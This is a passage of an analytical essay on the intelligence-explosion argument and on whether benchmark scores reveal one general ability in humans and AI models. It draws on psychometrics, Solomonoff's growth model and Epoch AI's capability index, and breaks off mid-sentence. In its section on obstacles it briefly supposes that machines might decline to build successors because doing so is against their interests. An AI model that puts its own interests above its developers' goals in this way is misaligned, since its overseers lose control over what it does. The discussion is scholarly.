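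Someone who is free to choose the scale can also make the premises true too easily. Suppose each machine can build a slightly better one, without end, and the share of a set of programming problems they solve rises from 90 per cent to 95, 97.5 and so on towards 100. If we score each machine by the number of problems it attempts for each one it fails, the scores are 10, 20, 40 and so on, and they keep doubling forever. Strict tracking holds on this scale. Under a literal reading of Chalmers's definitions, programming ability explodes, even though the first machine could already solve 90 per cent of the problems.

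Whether this counts as an explosion depends on the consequences of failure. Reducing failures a hundredfold might hardly matter in a program that recommends films, but could matter enormously in one that makes thousands of decisions in a row, any of which could ruin the result. Chalmers seems to have seen the difficulty, because he adds in brackets that one might also require degrees of G to correspond to degrees of the ability "in some formal or intuitive sense". The argument needs this requirement, so it still needs a measure on which ratios are meaningful.

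Such a measure is probably easier to find for programming than for intelligence, because programmers produce things that people can count and time. But if one program writes code twice as fast as another and makes three times as many errors, we can't rank them without deciding how much an error matters. A natural unit also doesn't guarantee proportionality. A programmer who halves the time it takes to write a program has improved by a definite amount on a ratio scale, but may be no better at designing AI.

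If we know only how the systems rank, we can still make a weaker version of the argument. People create a machine that programs better than they do, that machine creates a better one, and so on. Every machine in the series then outranks every human programmer. But each gain might be smaller than the last, so we cannot conclude from the ranking alone that the machines will become far better than people.

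### Better in every domain

Good and Bostrom avoid an overall score in another way. Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and Bostrom's superintelligence surpasses them in virtually every domain of interest. One system dominates another when it is better in every domain compared. Establishing dominance requires a ranking within each domain, but no way of weighing one domain against another. The table ranks two machines and two people at three tasks.

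| | Writing software | Proving theorems | Negotiating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 1st | 2nd | 1st |
| Machine B | 2nd | 1st | 4th |
| Person C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Person D | 4th | 4th | 3rd |

Machine A dominates both people, so it ranks above them whatever weights we give the tasks. Machine B is the best at proving theorems but the worst at negotiating, so dominance doesn't rank it against A or either person.

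Dominance makes the first step of Good's argument secure. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that is better than people at all such activities is by definition better at designing machines, and nobody has to show that intelligence and design ability are correlated. The definition does not guarantee that the machine's successor will dominate it in turn. Machine A might design a successor that is a better designer but a worse negotiator, and this successor would not dominate A. If each machine did dominate its creator, the last one would dominate all the others, but the argument gives no reason to expect that each machine will.

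Mixed results are also more likely when the list of domains is longer. If abilities were unrelated, one of two randomly chosen systems would dominate the other across ten domains in only one comparison out of 512. Dominance is common only when abilities tend to rise together or one system is far ahead. A shorter list makes dominance easier to achieve, but someone then has to choose which domains to include, and Bostrom's "virtually" also requires a way of counting them.

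Both definitions also require a large lead, since Good's machine must *far* surpass people and Bostrom's must *greatly* exceed them. Dominance does not measure the size of a lead, though some domains have their own units for doing so, such as the time taken to prove a theorem. Relying on dominance replaces the single problem of measuring intelligence with many smaller measurement problems, some of them much easier.

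An explosion might begin without dominance, since Machine B, the poor negotiator, could be the best designer of AI. Chalmers notes that it could even start with a system whose overall intelligence is far below the human level, if that system can improve itself or design better ones. His theoretical example is the Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. When Schmidhuber responded that such machines were well on the way to an explosion, Chalmers hesitated to agree because the implementation lagged so far behind the theory.

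### Speed and numbers

Some versions of the argument use quantities that people already know how to measure. The speed explosion is the simplest. Yudkowsky described it in a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AI systems as capable as human researchers take over the work. The first doubling takes two years. As in Chalmers's example of machines that double in speed each generation, the next takes one year and the one after that six months, so the total time is:

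2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the machines are 1,024 times as fast as at the start, and less than a day and a half of the four years remains. Choosing another scale for intelligence would not change this result, because the argument uses only years and the speed of computers.

The weakness of this argument is that it assumes research consists entirely of thinking. If building each new generation of chips also takes six months, however fast the designers think, ten doublings take nine years instead of four, and each later doubling takes just over six months. Experiments also take time, and a one-day experiment would seem to last almost three years to a researcher who thinks a thousand times as fast as a person. Hutter argues that a faster agent can reflect for longer on each observation, which should improve its decisions, but that there may be a limit to what it can achieve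 with limited information.

In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback, and he did not defend it as a forecast. He said that nothing justified assuming that the doublings would continue forever, and that the scenario ignored "increases in intelligence rather than mere speed". He considered the projection pessimistic because he expected improvements in intelligence to speed up progress further.

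Chalmers credits the argument for a speed explosion to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, counted researchers as well as speed. His model begins when machines can solve problems about as well as people in fields such as computer science. It has two equations:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, including its artificial members, with the original human community counting as 1. x is the amount of computing power a dollar buys, which also starts at 1, and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, the community grows faster when computing is cheaper. In the second, computing gets cheaper faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733, so that a community that stayed at its original size would halve the cost of computing every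 four years, and one twice as large would halve it every two years.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware equivalent to ten thousand human brains would cost 100 billion dollars in 1985 and 100 million forty years later. If people then spent ten million dollars a year on it, R would be 0.1, and c would become infinite after about 11 years. According to the equations, the community doubles in a little over five years, grows tenfold in just under ten, and grows a hundredfold about six weeks before c becomes infinite. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought a hundredfold increase was very likely.

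These quantities make it possible to test the model against evidence. The model assumes that a given amount of research always cuts the cost of computing by the same percentage. But Thorstad cites economic research showing that the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry kept up its rate of progress only by greatly increasing labour and capital. If productivity fell as fast as Solomonoff's community grew, computing would keep getting cheaper at its old rate and there would be no explosion to infinity. This dispute does not depend on the choice of scale, unlike the dispute over whether intelligence grows exponentially.

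But counting artificial researchers requires judging how much research each one can do. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a hypothetical company that replaces each of its human researchers with 30 AI systems of the same ability that think 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much thinking, and the number of systems and their speed are both on ratio scales. Saying that the systems have "the same ability" compares them with people, but only at one job, and does not require a measure of general intelligence.

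Research output also does not always grow in proportion to the number of researchers. Solomonoff argued in an afterthought that a machine with n times the capacity would be much more than n times as productive, because its parts could share everything they knew, while two scientists can only talk to each other. Hutter is less confident about the benefits of adding individuals. A larger society may produce more inventions per year, but each member's intelligence stays bounded if its computing resources are fixed. He sees no clear tendency for decisions to become more intelligent as more individuals take part in them.

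*Rebooting the Singularity*, a paper by Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the available computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that identical copies of an AI researcher lack the different ideas and backgrounds of human researchers. Kirk-Giannini replied that copies of a talented researcher, Ava, could retrain and work on different tasks, while a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less talented ones. The critic agreed that a few copies of Ava would increase output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns in a company staffed entirely by Avas, who would all share her blind spots. Both points seem right, and which matters more probably depends on how many copies there are and how different they can become.

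### Three kinds of obstacle

Chalmers summarises his analysis as "self-amplification plus correlation plus manifestation = singularity", and each part could fail. Structural obstacles would prevent any interesting ability from amplifying itself. Correlation obstacles would prevent the abilities people care about from rising with a self-amplifying ability. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which stop people or machines from using abilities they have.

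Chalmers divides structural obstacles into limits, failure of takeoff and diminishing returns, which differ in how much measurement they require. Takeoff fails if people cannot create anything better than themselves at G, which depends only on order. Whether there is a limit, meaning a best possible system, also depends only on order, but whether people are near it depends on distance. Diminishing returns depend entirely on the sizes of the gains. Chalmers considers them the most serious structural obstacle, so his restatement leaves the hardest part of the measurement problem unsolved.

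Designers might also reach a point where every small change makes a system worse, even though much better systems exist. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely to stop them for long, because there are so many ways to vary a design. Designers can also make what he calls a leap to a very different design that looks promising.

Several commentators argued that there are structural obstacles. McDermott objected that shrinking gains reach a limit, and also that no method of making AI can be improved without end. Chalmers replied that he needs an improvable method only to get from AI to AI+, which takes just a small improvement. After that, he expects more intelligent systems to find new methods. This answers the objection as stated, but the rest of the argument then depends on the proportionality thesis, for which he has less evidence.

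The AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord argued that ordinary computers can never create machines that compute more than ordinary computers can, so AI++ is out of reach. Chalmers replied that abilities from a mouse's to Einstein's already fall within what ordinary computers can compute, and that nothing suggests people are near the upper limit. He added that even if no better methods of thinking exist, an increase in speed and numbers might produce something very close to AI++. This second argument avoids the proportionality thesis, but it still relies on a judgement that enough speed and numbers amount to a very large gain in ability.

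Manifestation obstacles hardly depend on measurement. They include disasters, shortages of energy or money, a lack of interest in building better machines, and deliberate prevention. Chalmers thinks the motivational ones are the most likely to stop an explosion. Machines might decline to create successors, perhaps because they realise that it is against their interests. Governments might intervene, but when he raised this with cadets and staff at West Point, they agreed that the United States would not, for fear that another country would build such machines first. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", an AI+ built to stop others from building AI+ until people understood the risks better. Chalmers doubts this would work, because the nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary system of the same level, and more advanced systems might exist by the time it was ready.

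Correlation obstacles would not prevent the explosion, but they would make it much less important. Machines might become superb programmers but remain poor at science, diplomacy or war. Chalmers expects enough abilities to rise together to make an explosion interesting. He also thinks design ability will correlate more strongly with the ability to create good scientists or diplomats than with the ability to be one. But he calls the strength of these correlations an open question.

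## Whether test scores reveal one general ability, in people and in AI systems

For more than a century, psychologists have measured how closely different abilities correlate in people. AI researchers now apply the same methods to models' benchmark scores. Scores on very different tests correlate in both groups, and strongly among AI models. A single overall score therefore loses less information than pluralists might expect. But a single underlying ability is only one of several possible explanations for the correlations.

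### Spearman's general factor

In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman discovered that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, including tests of different skills. He proposed that each score is the sum of a general factor he called g, a factor specific to that test, and chance error. In this model, the specific factors are unrelated to one another, so only g makes the tests correlate.

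The correlation between a test and g is the test's loading. If g is all that two tests have in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings. Suppose that vocabulary and arithmetic scores correlate at 0.72, vocabulary and memory at 0.63, and arithmetic and memory at 0.56. The square of vocabulary's loading is then:

0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81

Vocabulary therefore has a loading of 0.9, and arithmetic and memory must have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 to give the right products. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of its variation that g accounts for, which is 81 per cent for vocabulary, 64 per cent for arithmetic and 49 per cent for memory, or about 65 per cent on average.

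Checking Spearman's theory requires at least four tests, because almost any three positive correlations fit some set of loadings. If a fourth test correlates with vocabulary at 0.54, the theory implies that its loading is 0.6 and that it correlates with arithmetic at 0.48 and with memory at 0.42. The statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007) that Spearman's original data came close to passing checks of this kind, but that larger and more varied data sets failed them. Psychologists responded by adding factors for domains such as memory and verbal ability. In the usual modern version, these domain factors explain why similar tests correlate especially strongly, and g explains why the domains correlate with one another.

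The positive correlations between people's scores on different mental tests are well established. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes the psychologist John Carroll's re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies. In every study, the tests correlated positively, and a general component accounted for around 40 per cent of the differences in people's performance, sometimes more.

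The correlations between individual tests are fairly weak. *Pathfinder*, a paper that introduces a short test of g in the form of a game, gives an average of about 0.30 across more than 460 data sets. This is compatible with the figure of 40 per cent. Researchers often measure g by the first principal component, the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of their variation as possible. If seven tests all correlate at 0.30, this component captures 40 per cent of the variation. With three such tests it captures 53 per cent, so percentages from large and small sets of tests are not directly comparable.

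Deary and colleagues also report what intelligence scores predict. Scores at about age 11 have correlated at up to 0.8 with national exam results at 16, and at between 0.6 and 0.7 with intelligence scores at about 80. Intelligence correlates moderately with job performance, and somewhat more strongly in complex jobs. An advantage of 15 IQ points in youth goes with a 20 to 25 per cent lower risk of death and of various illnesses over the following decades, a correlation of only about 0.15 to 0.2. Of the factors psychologists can extract from the tests, g is usually the best predictor. But Deary and colleagues say it is still a mystery why the tests correlate with one another.

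### A hundred small abilities

The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores could correlate in the pattern Spearman found without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 100 small, independent abilities, and each test score is the sum of the abilities that the test uses. The vocabulary test uses 81 abilities, the arithmetic test 64 and the memory test 49, with each set chosen at random.

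Vocabulary and arithmetic then share about 52 abilities. Their correlation is 52 divided by the square root of 81 × 64, or 52/72, which is about 0.72. The other two pairs share about 40 and 31 abilities, so their correlations are about 0.63 and 0.56. These three correlations are the same as before, so factor analysis would produce the same loadings. A fourth test that used 36 of the abilities would also pass Spearman's check. In this model, a high loading means only that a test uses many of the abilities.

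Shalizi ran a larger version on a computer. He simulated 1,000 people with 2,766 independent abilities and gave them 11 tests, each using a different selection of those abilities. A single factor accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in scores, and the scores passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor. Over 1,000 repetitions, a single factor accounted for 29 per cent of the variation on average.

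More broadly, he objects that factor analysis always finds a general factor when all the correlations are positive. Even when he picked positive correlations for five imaginary tests at random, a single factor accounted for 47 per cent of the variation on average. He also thinks designing intelligence tests is circular, because psychologists are unlikely to accept a new test unless it correlates with the old ones. In one of his examples, removing the test that fitted worst raised the factor's share of the variation from 56 to 68 per cent.

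Deary and colleagues reject a similar criticism by the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who said that the statistical method makes g inevitable. A general factor is inevitable once the correlations are all positive, but the method does not make them positive. The choice of tests may explain some of the positive correlations, but it seems unlikely to explain all of them, because Carroll found them even in studies by researchers who had claimed that there was no general factor.

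Defenders of g also point out that two different sets of varied tests rank people in much the same order, whereas Shalizi had argued that the factors from two sets would agree only by luck. But this agreement is not strong evidence for a general ability either, because Thomson's model predicts it. If each set has ten tests and each test uses a random half of the small abilities, total scores on the two sets will correlate at about 0.91.

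The genetic evidence has the same weakness. Deary and colleagues cite a study in which a general genetic factor accounted for 58 per cent of the genetic variation across seven tests. They take this as some support for genetic effects on a general factor. Shalizi answers such arguments by saying that a sum of independent heritable abilities is itself heritable, just as the sum of a person's height and blood fat level would be. If two tests use the same small ability, the genes that affect that ability will affect scores on both.

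The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected to Thomson's model because some very narrow tests have high loadings on g, although they should use few abilities. Some apparently unrelated tests also correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage can impair one specific skill, whereas the model predicts effects on many tests at once. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, are not sure that the evidence for these objections is robust. But Shalizi concedes that the model fits a single factor too well, since real intelligence tests fail the statistical check that his invented scores passed. He offers the model only to prove that the usual evidence for g is inconclusive, not as a realistic account of thinking.

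### Process overlap and mutualism

Another difficulty with Thomson's model is that nobody has identified the small abilities. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway tried to do so in 2016 with process overlap theory. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues explain in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (2021) that each test question requires several mental processes. Some belong to one domain, such as spatial or verbal thinking. Others control attention, for example by keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and are necessary for a wide variety of questions. No single process is necessary for every question, so the theory involves no general ability.

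To answer a question correctly, a person must succeed in every domain it draws on, and strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another. Suppose a puzzle needs both attention and spatial thinking, and someone has a 50 per cent chance of meeting the demands on attention and a 95 per cent chance of meeting the spatial ones. Their chance of solving it is 47.5 per cent. Perfect spatial thinking would raise this only to 50 per cent, but raising the chance for attention to 80 per cent would give 76 per cent. Poor attention would limit scores on many kinds of test in this way, which would make the scores correlate.

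Conway and colleagues admit that the theory does not yet specify the attention processes or how they are related, so it is rather unclear how the theory differs from belief in g. It is a real alternative if the processes vary independently, but if they all rise and fall together, they look a lot like a general ability.

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) offers a different explanation, mutualism, in which abilities help one another to grow. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies for thinking, and better strategies make more efficient use of memory. The paper compares the mind to a lake. If some lakes had cleaner water, more plants and more kinds of fish than others, a factor analysis would find a general factor for lakes. That factor would not have to reflect a single underlying cause, because the parts of an ecosystem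 affect one another.

In the model, each ability has its own limit, which depends on the person, but other abilities can push it higher. With two abilities, x₁ and x₂, limits K₁ and K₂, and an influence of 0.2 in each direction, the final levels are:

x₁ = K₁ + 0.2x₂

x₂ = K₂ + 0.2x₁

If a child has a limit of 6 for both vocabulary and reasoning, both abilities grow to 7.5. If only the vocabulary limit rises to 10, vocabulary grows to 11.7, and reasoning also improves, from 7.5 to 8.3. Among many children whose two limits are unrelated and vary equally, the final abilities would correlate at 0.38.

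There is some direct evidence of such influences. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* cites research in which vocabulary growth helped people improve at reasoning with abstract patterns, and vice versa. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objected that g is already stable from age three, whereas mutualism seems to predict that correlations start low and grow during childhood. Van der Maas and Kan have disputed his premises.

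Correlations alone may never show whether test scores reflect one general ability. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that if all the influences between abilities are equal, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a single factor with equal loadings. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as experiments that train one ability and test whether others improve.

### Differences between people

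Van der Maas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of summary. When several thermometers all give higher readings in the same rooms, the readings have a common cause, the temperature of each room. An economic index also summarises numbers, such as output and employment, but it doesn't cause them. If g is like temperature, raising it would raise every ability, but if it is like an economic index, it can be raised only by raising the abilities that make it up. An intelligence explosion would be simpler to describe in the first case, because each machine would only have to increase one quantity in its successor.

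Borsboom and colleagues warned that even if g causes the differences between people, it may not cause anything inside any one of them. To draw conclusions about what happens inside a person, researchers would have to model that person's mental processes.

A pattern between people can differ from the pattern within one person. For example, fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist who speeds up will probably make more mistakes.

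An ability that everyone has to the same degree causes no differences in test scores, so it doesn't appear as a factor, even if people depend on it heavily. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a widely used intelligence test, notes that the theory of general intelligence nevertheless treats g, the general factor, as something at work within each person.

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected to the causal claim, arguing that a variable that causes differences between people must also be a cause within each person. *What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) credits Weinberger with spelling out how strong the assumptions behind models that make this claim are. If Weinberger is right, people who believe g is a cause must identify something that acts inside people, as well as show that test scores correlate.

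### A single index for AI models

Epoch AI calculates its Capabilities Index from scores on 41 benchmarks. Many models have scores on only some of these, so Epoch links the benchmarks through models that have scores on more than one.

Suppose model A scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark and 12 per cent on a hard one. If the item response curve described earlier has a slope of 1 for both, the hard benchmark is about 2 units more difficult. Model B has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 50 per cent, which puts it 2 units above A. Model C has taken only the easy one and scored 27 per cent, which puts it 1 unit below A. B is therefore 3 units ahead of C, although the two never took the same benchmark.

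Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics and software engineering. But the single number predicts most benchmark scores well, which it could not do if models' abilities were unrelated. (It could do so without its points being equal units, and without people having a place on the scale.)

The benchmarks also rank the models in similar orders. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. These correlations are more than twice the average of 0.30 among human mental tests, though the comparison is rough because they are rank correlations.

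### "Claudiness"

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what is left in benchmark scores after removing the general component. The analysis used benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores. It filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. The first principal component captured about half the variation in scores, and every benchmark contributed to it positively.

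The second component was much smaller, and barely larger than random data would produce. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at tasks such as operating a computer or managing a factory in a video game, and relatively bad at vision and difficult mathematics. The analyst struggled to name this combination until a colleague recognised it as typical of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI.

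Epoch AI considers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at many kinds of tasks, so increasing it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

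The contingent world resembles one of Shalizi's examples, in which three separate mental skills correlate because good nutrition, health and schooling improve all of them. The general factor would then measure the quality of a child's upbringing. For an AI model, it might measure how much money and computing power its developer had.

The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models overtook specialised programs at many tasks just by learning to predict ordinary text from the web. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and practical computer tasks and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data also suggests a contingent world, though such training could improve performance on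 other tasks too.

A better test would be a benchmark unlike anything in the models' training. If the models' general scores predicted their results on it, that would support the deep explanation. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which benchmarks would qualify.

### Newer models and larger models

AI models differ in age, measured by technical progress, far more than people taking an intelligence test do. This can create correlations between largely unrelated abilities. The table gives invented scores for four models.

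| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Older model 1 | 20 | 30 |
| Older model 2 | 30 | 20 |
| Newer model 1 | 80 | 90 |
| Newer model 2 | 90 | 80 |

Within each generation, the model that scores higher in math scores lower in coding. Across all four models, however, the two scores correlate at 0.95, because the newer models score much higher in both.

Epoch AI warns that its own correlations depend on this effect. One of its benchmarks has results for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

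In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) tried to remove the effect of time. On five benchmarks of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation among 19 models. Krakauer then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model scored above or below that line. The first component still accounted for 77 per cent. So in this small sample, progress over time explains part of the general factor but not most of it.

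Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92 per cent among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 80 per cent among those from the next six months. It fell to 64 per cent among later models, from the period when developers began to release systems trained to reason at length before answering. The decline could be real, but the three groups contain eight, seven and four models, and four is too few to establish it. By the end, models were also close to the maximum score on some of the benchmarks, so the remaining differences may be mostly chance.

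Subtracting the general component from benchmark scores produces negative correlations between what remains, even without specialisation. If five benchmarks all correlate equally, the average correlation after subtraction is exactly −0.25. Krakauer found that seven of the ten correlations between the five benchmarks were negative after this subtraction, with an average of −0.24, and interpreted this as a sign of specialisation. The pairs that stayed positive are better evidence of specialisation. Competition mathematics still correlated with advanced science questions, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with writing short programs, at 0.53.

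Removing the effect of release date does not remove the effect of size, since developers release small and large models at the same time. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores largely reflects a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Size predicts a language model's performance quite well, and no comparable predictor exists for people. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several capabilities and the capabilities affect the scores. The statistical model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than ordinary factor analysis did, and the dominant factor disappeared. It also predicted scores on new benchmarks better than methods that rely on size but ignore measurement error.

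This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the general factor as a discovery about how models think. The correlations could arise because larger models have more of a single general ability, but they could just as easily arise because size improves many separate abilities. In the second case, a successor that is better for some other reason, such as special training in programming, would not necessarily be better at everything.

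### One factor, two or three

Studies of AI models have found different numbers of factors. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues found three, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting text). In a 2024 analysis of 591 models on 12 benchmarks, Ilić and Gignac found one general factor, which accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation. They thought "achievement" was a better name for it than "intelligence", because the benchmarks seemed to test acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

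*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor. The paper describes this as strong evidence for a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing, so it introduces a set of more basic and varied cognitive tests.

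The ADeLe Team, which has developed its own method of evaluating AI, attributes the conflicting results to the fact that factor analysis needs a stable population and a diverse set of tests, which are available for people but not for AI. The structure of human abilities changes little over time, whereas AI models change every few months. Psychologists also spent decades assembling varied tests for people, but most analyses of AI use a moderate number of similar benchmarks.

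The number of factors can change when the population changes, even if the nature of the abilities stays the same. Suppose that no model in one generation can do multi-step reasoning, half the models in the next can, and all of them can in the third. Reasoning can appear as a factor only in the second generation, because that is the only one in which models differ in whether they can do it.

The team's alternative, ADeLe, starts from a fixed list of 18 capabilities, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. A scoring guide rates how much of each capability a task demands. Researchers then record how a model's success rate falls as each demand rises. The resulting profile of the model does not depend on which other models they tested. The team used the ratings to check 14 benchmarks, and none measured exactly the capabilities its makers claimed.

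The profiles can predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task. The method was tested on kinds of task that were not in the data used for the predictions. Given one task that a model solved and one that it failed, it rated the solved task as the more likely success between 73 and 85 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The team argue that a single index such as Epoch AI's predicts and explains less, and that its scale shifts as new models and benchmarks are added.

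The 18 capabilities could give useful predictions without being 18 separate abilities. Experts chose the list in advance, and some of the capabilities may always rise together. The team says the initial choice of list matters little as long as researchers test how well it predicts results. This suggests the capabilities are a practical way to describe models and not necessarily the real divisions of their intelligence.

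AI models could have only one to three underlying capabilities and still be "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and very bad at others, although the team thinks these claims are inconsistent. A factor describes differences between models, whereas jaggedness is a difference between tasks within one model. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on translation, and 10, 20 and 30 on counting objects. One factor accounts for every difference between the models, because each model's counting score is exactly 60 points below its translation score. All three are also extremely jagged. A person who scored 60 on both tasks would be worse than every model at translation and better than every model at counting, so the factor that ranks the models perfectly could not be used to rank the person among them.

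## Whether people and AI systems can be placed on one scale

A test puts a person and an AI system on one scale only if it measures the same ability in both and is equally hard for both at the same level of ability. Psychologists can check this for two groups of people, such as speakers of different languages or members of different generations. Their reasoning helps explain why comparisons between people and machines give conflicting results.

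### Fair and unfair questions

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if people of equal ability have the same chance of each score, whichever group they belong to. Suppose an arithmetic test asks how many balls remain in a cricket over after the bowler has delivered four. An over has six balls, so the answer is two. An American child who is as good at subtraction as an Indian child is still more likely to get this question wrong. Psychologists use the term differential item functioning when a question is harder for one group than for another of equal ability.

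A test is invariant if each question's item response curve has the same slope and difficulty for everyone. If only the slopes are the same, researchers can compare a gap between two Americans with a gap between two Indians, but they can't say whether the Americans or the Indians are better at arithmetic.

To find an unfair question, researchers compare American and Indian children who did equally well on the rest of the test. If the Americans do much worse on the cricket question, the question is probably unfair. This method assumes that most of the other questions are fair, so it doesn't work when half the test favours one group and half favours the other.

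Suppose a person scores 88 per cent on a set of visual puzzles and 27 per cent on a science exam, while a machine scores 27 per cent on the puzzles and 88 per cent on the exam. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a score of 88 per cent means an ability 2 units above the test's difficulty, and 27 per cent means an ability 1 unit below it. At least three descriptions fit these scores exactly.

| Assumption | Machine compared with person | What follows |
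|---|---|---|
| The puzzles are fair | 3 units behind | The science exam is 6 units easier for machines |
| The science exam is fair | 3 units ahead | The puzzles are 6 units harder for machines |
| The two tests are equally unfair, in opposite directions | Level | Each test is off by 3 units |

More puzzles and science questions of the same kind would not help to choose between these descriptions. Another option is to treat both tests as fair and give up the single scale. The machine would then have less puzzle-solving ability than the person and more scientific ability.

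### The Flynn effect

Comparing generations of people raises a milder version of this problem. In many countries, IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a rise called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it. Flynn thought these gains could not be taken at face value, because a century of them would mean that an average person from the 1920s would score about 70 today, close to the usual threshold for an intellectual disability.

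The gains were also uneven. By Flynn's figures, American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on a test that asks how two things are alike, but only 2 to 4 points on arithmetic, general knowledge and vocabulary. A child who says that dogs and rabbits are both mammals gets full marks. Flynn suggested that someone in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, a sensible answer that gets no marks.

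If the gains came from a rise in the abilities the tests were meant to measure, scores should have risen most on the tests that depend most on those abilities. The psychologist Jelte Wicherts and colleagues checked this in 2004 with five sets of data from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. Scores had risen too much on some tests and too little on others to fit the pattern. They concluded that the gains were not simply a rise in those abilities.

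Part of the rise may still have been a real gain in intelligence. But the result undermines the assumption Hanson and Chalmers both made in their exchange, at least for the sake of argument, that IQ gains are gains in intelligence. If a test works differently for grandparents and grandchildren, who have the same kind of brain and usually the same language, nobody can assume it works the same way for a person and a language model.

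### Adding people to an index of AI models

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to put people on the scale that underlies Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. It collected published human scores on the same benchmarks, grouped them into four tiers, and entered each tier into the data as if it were another model. Average Humans were typically online workers, Skilled Generalists often had a PhD in another field, and Domain Experts had a PhD in the field being tested. The Top Performers tier held a few exceptional scores.

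With all 38 benchmarks included, average people, represented by online workers, scored above both the generalists and the experts. The workers had mostly taken common-sense tests, which are easy for people but have historically been hard for AI models. Those tests were therefore rated as difficult on the index, and passing them raised the workers' scores a lot. The generalists had mostly taken hard science exams and done badly.

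The expected order appeared only after the lab removed eight benchmarks that people find easy and on which they do best compared with machines. Average people then scored 0.55, generalists 1.54, experts 2.54 and top performers 4.53. Gemini 2.5 Pro was level with the experts, and GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, was slightly ahead of them at 2.81. By removing those benchmarks, the lab chose to treat the science exam in the table above as fair.

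Missing data caused part of the problem. When the lab kept all the benchmarks but guessed some of the missing human scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average people. The lab also had few actual human scores, only two to four for most groups. On one mathematics benchmark, a single computer science student represented the generalists. The top performers' position was based on two scores, one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the other from the best player at a geography game, and probably nobody alive could match both.

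A reader objected that models could not have passed average people, generalists and experts, because all three groups were still employable. The lab replied that its claim covered only closed-ended technical questions. Later evidence suggests this restriction matters a great deal. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index.

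### Four abilities instead of one

The lab's next attempt, in late August 2026, gave each person or model four abilities. The expected score on a benchmark is roughly:

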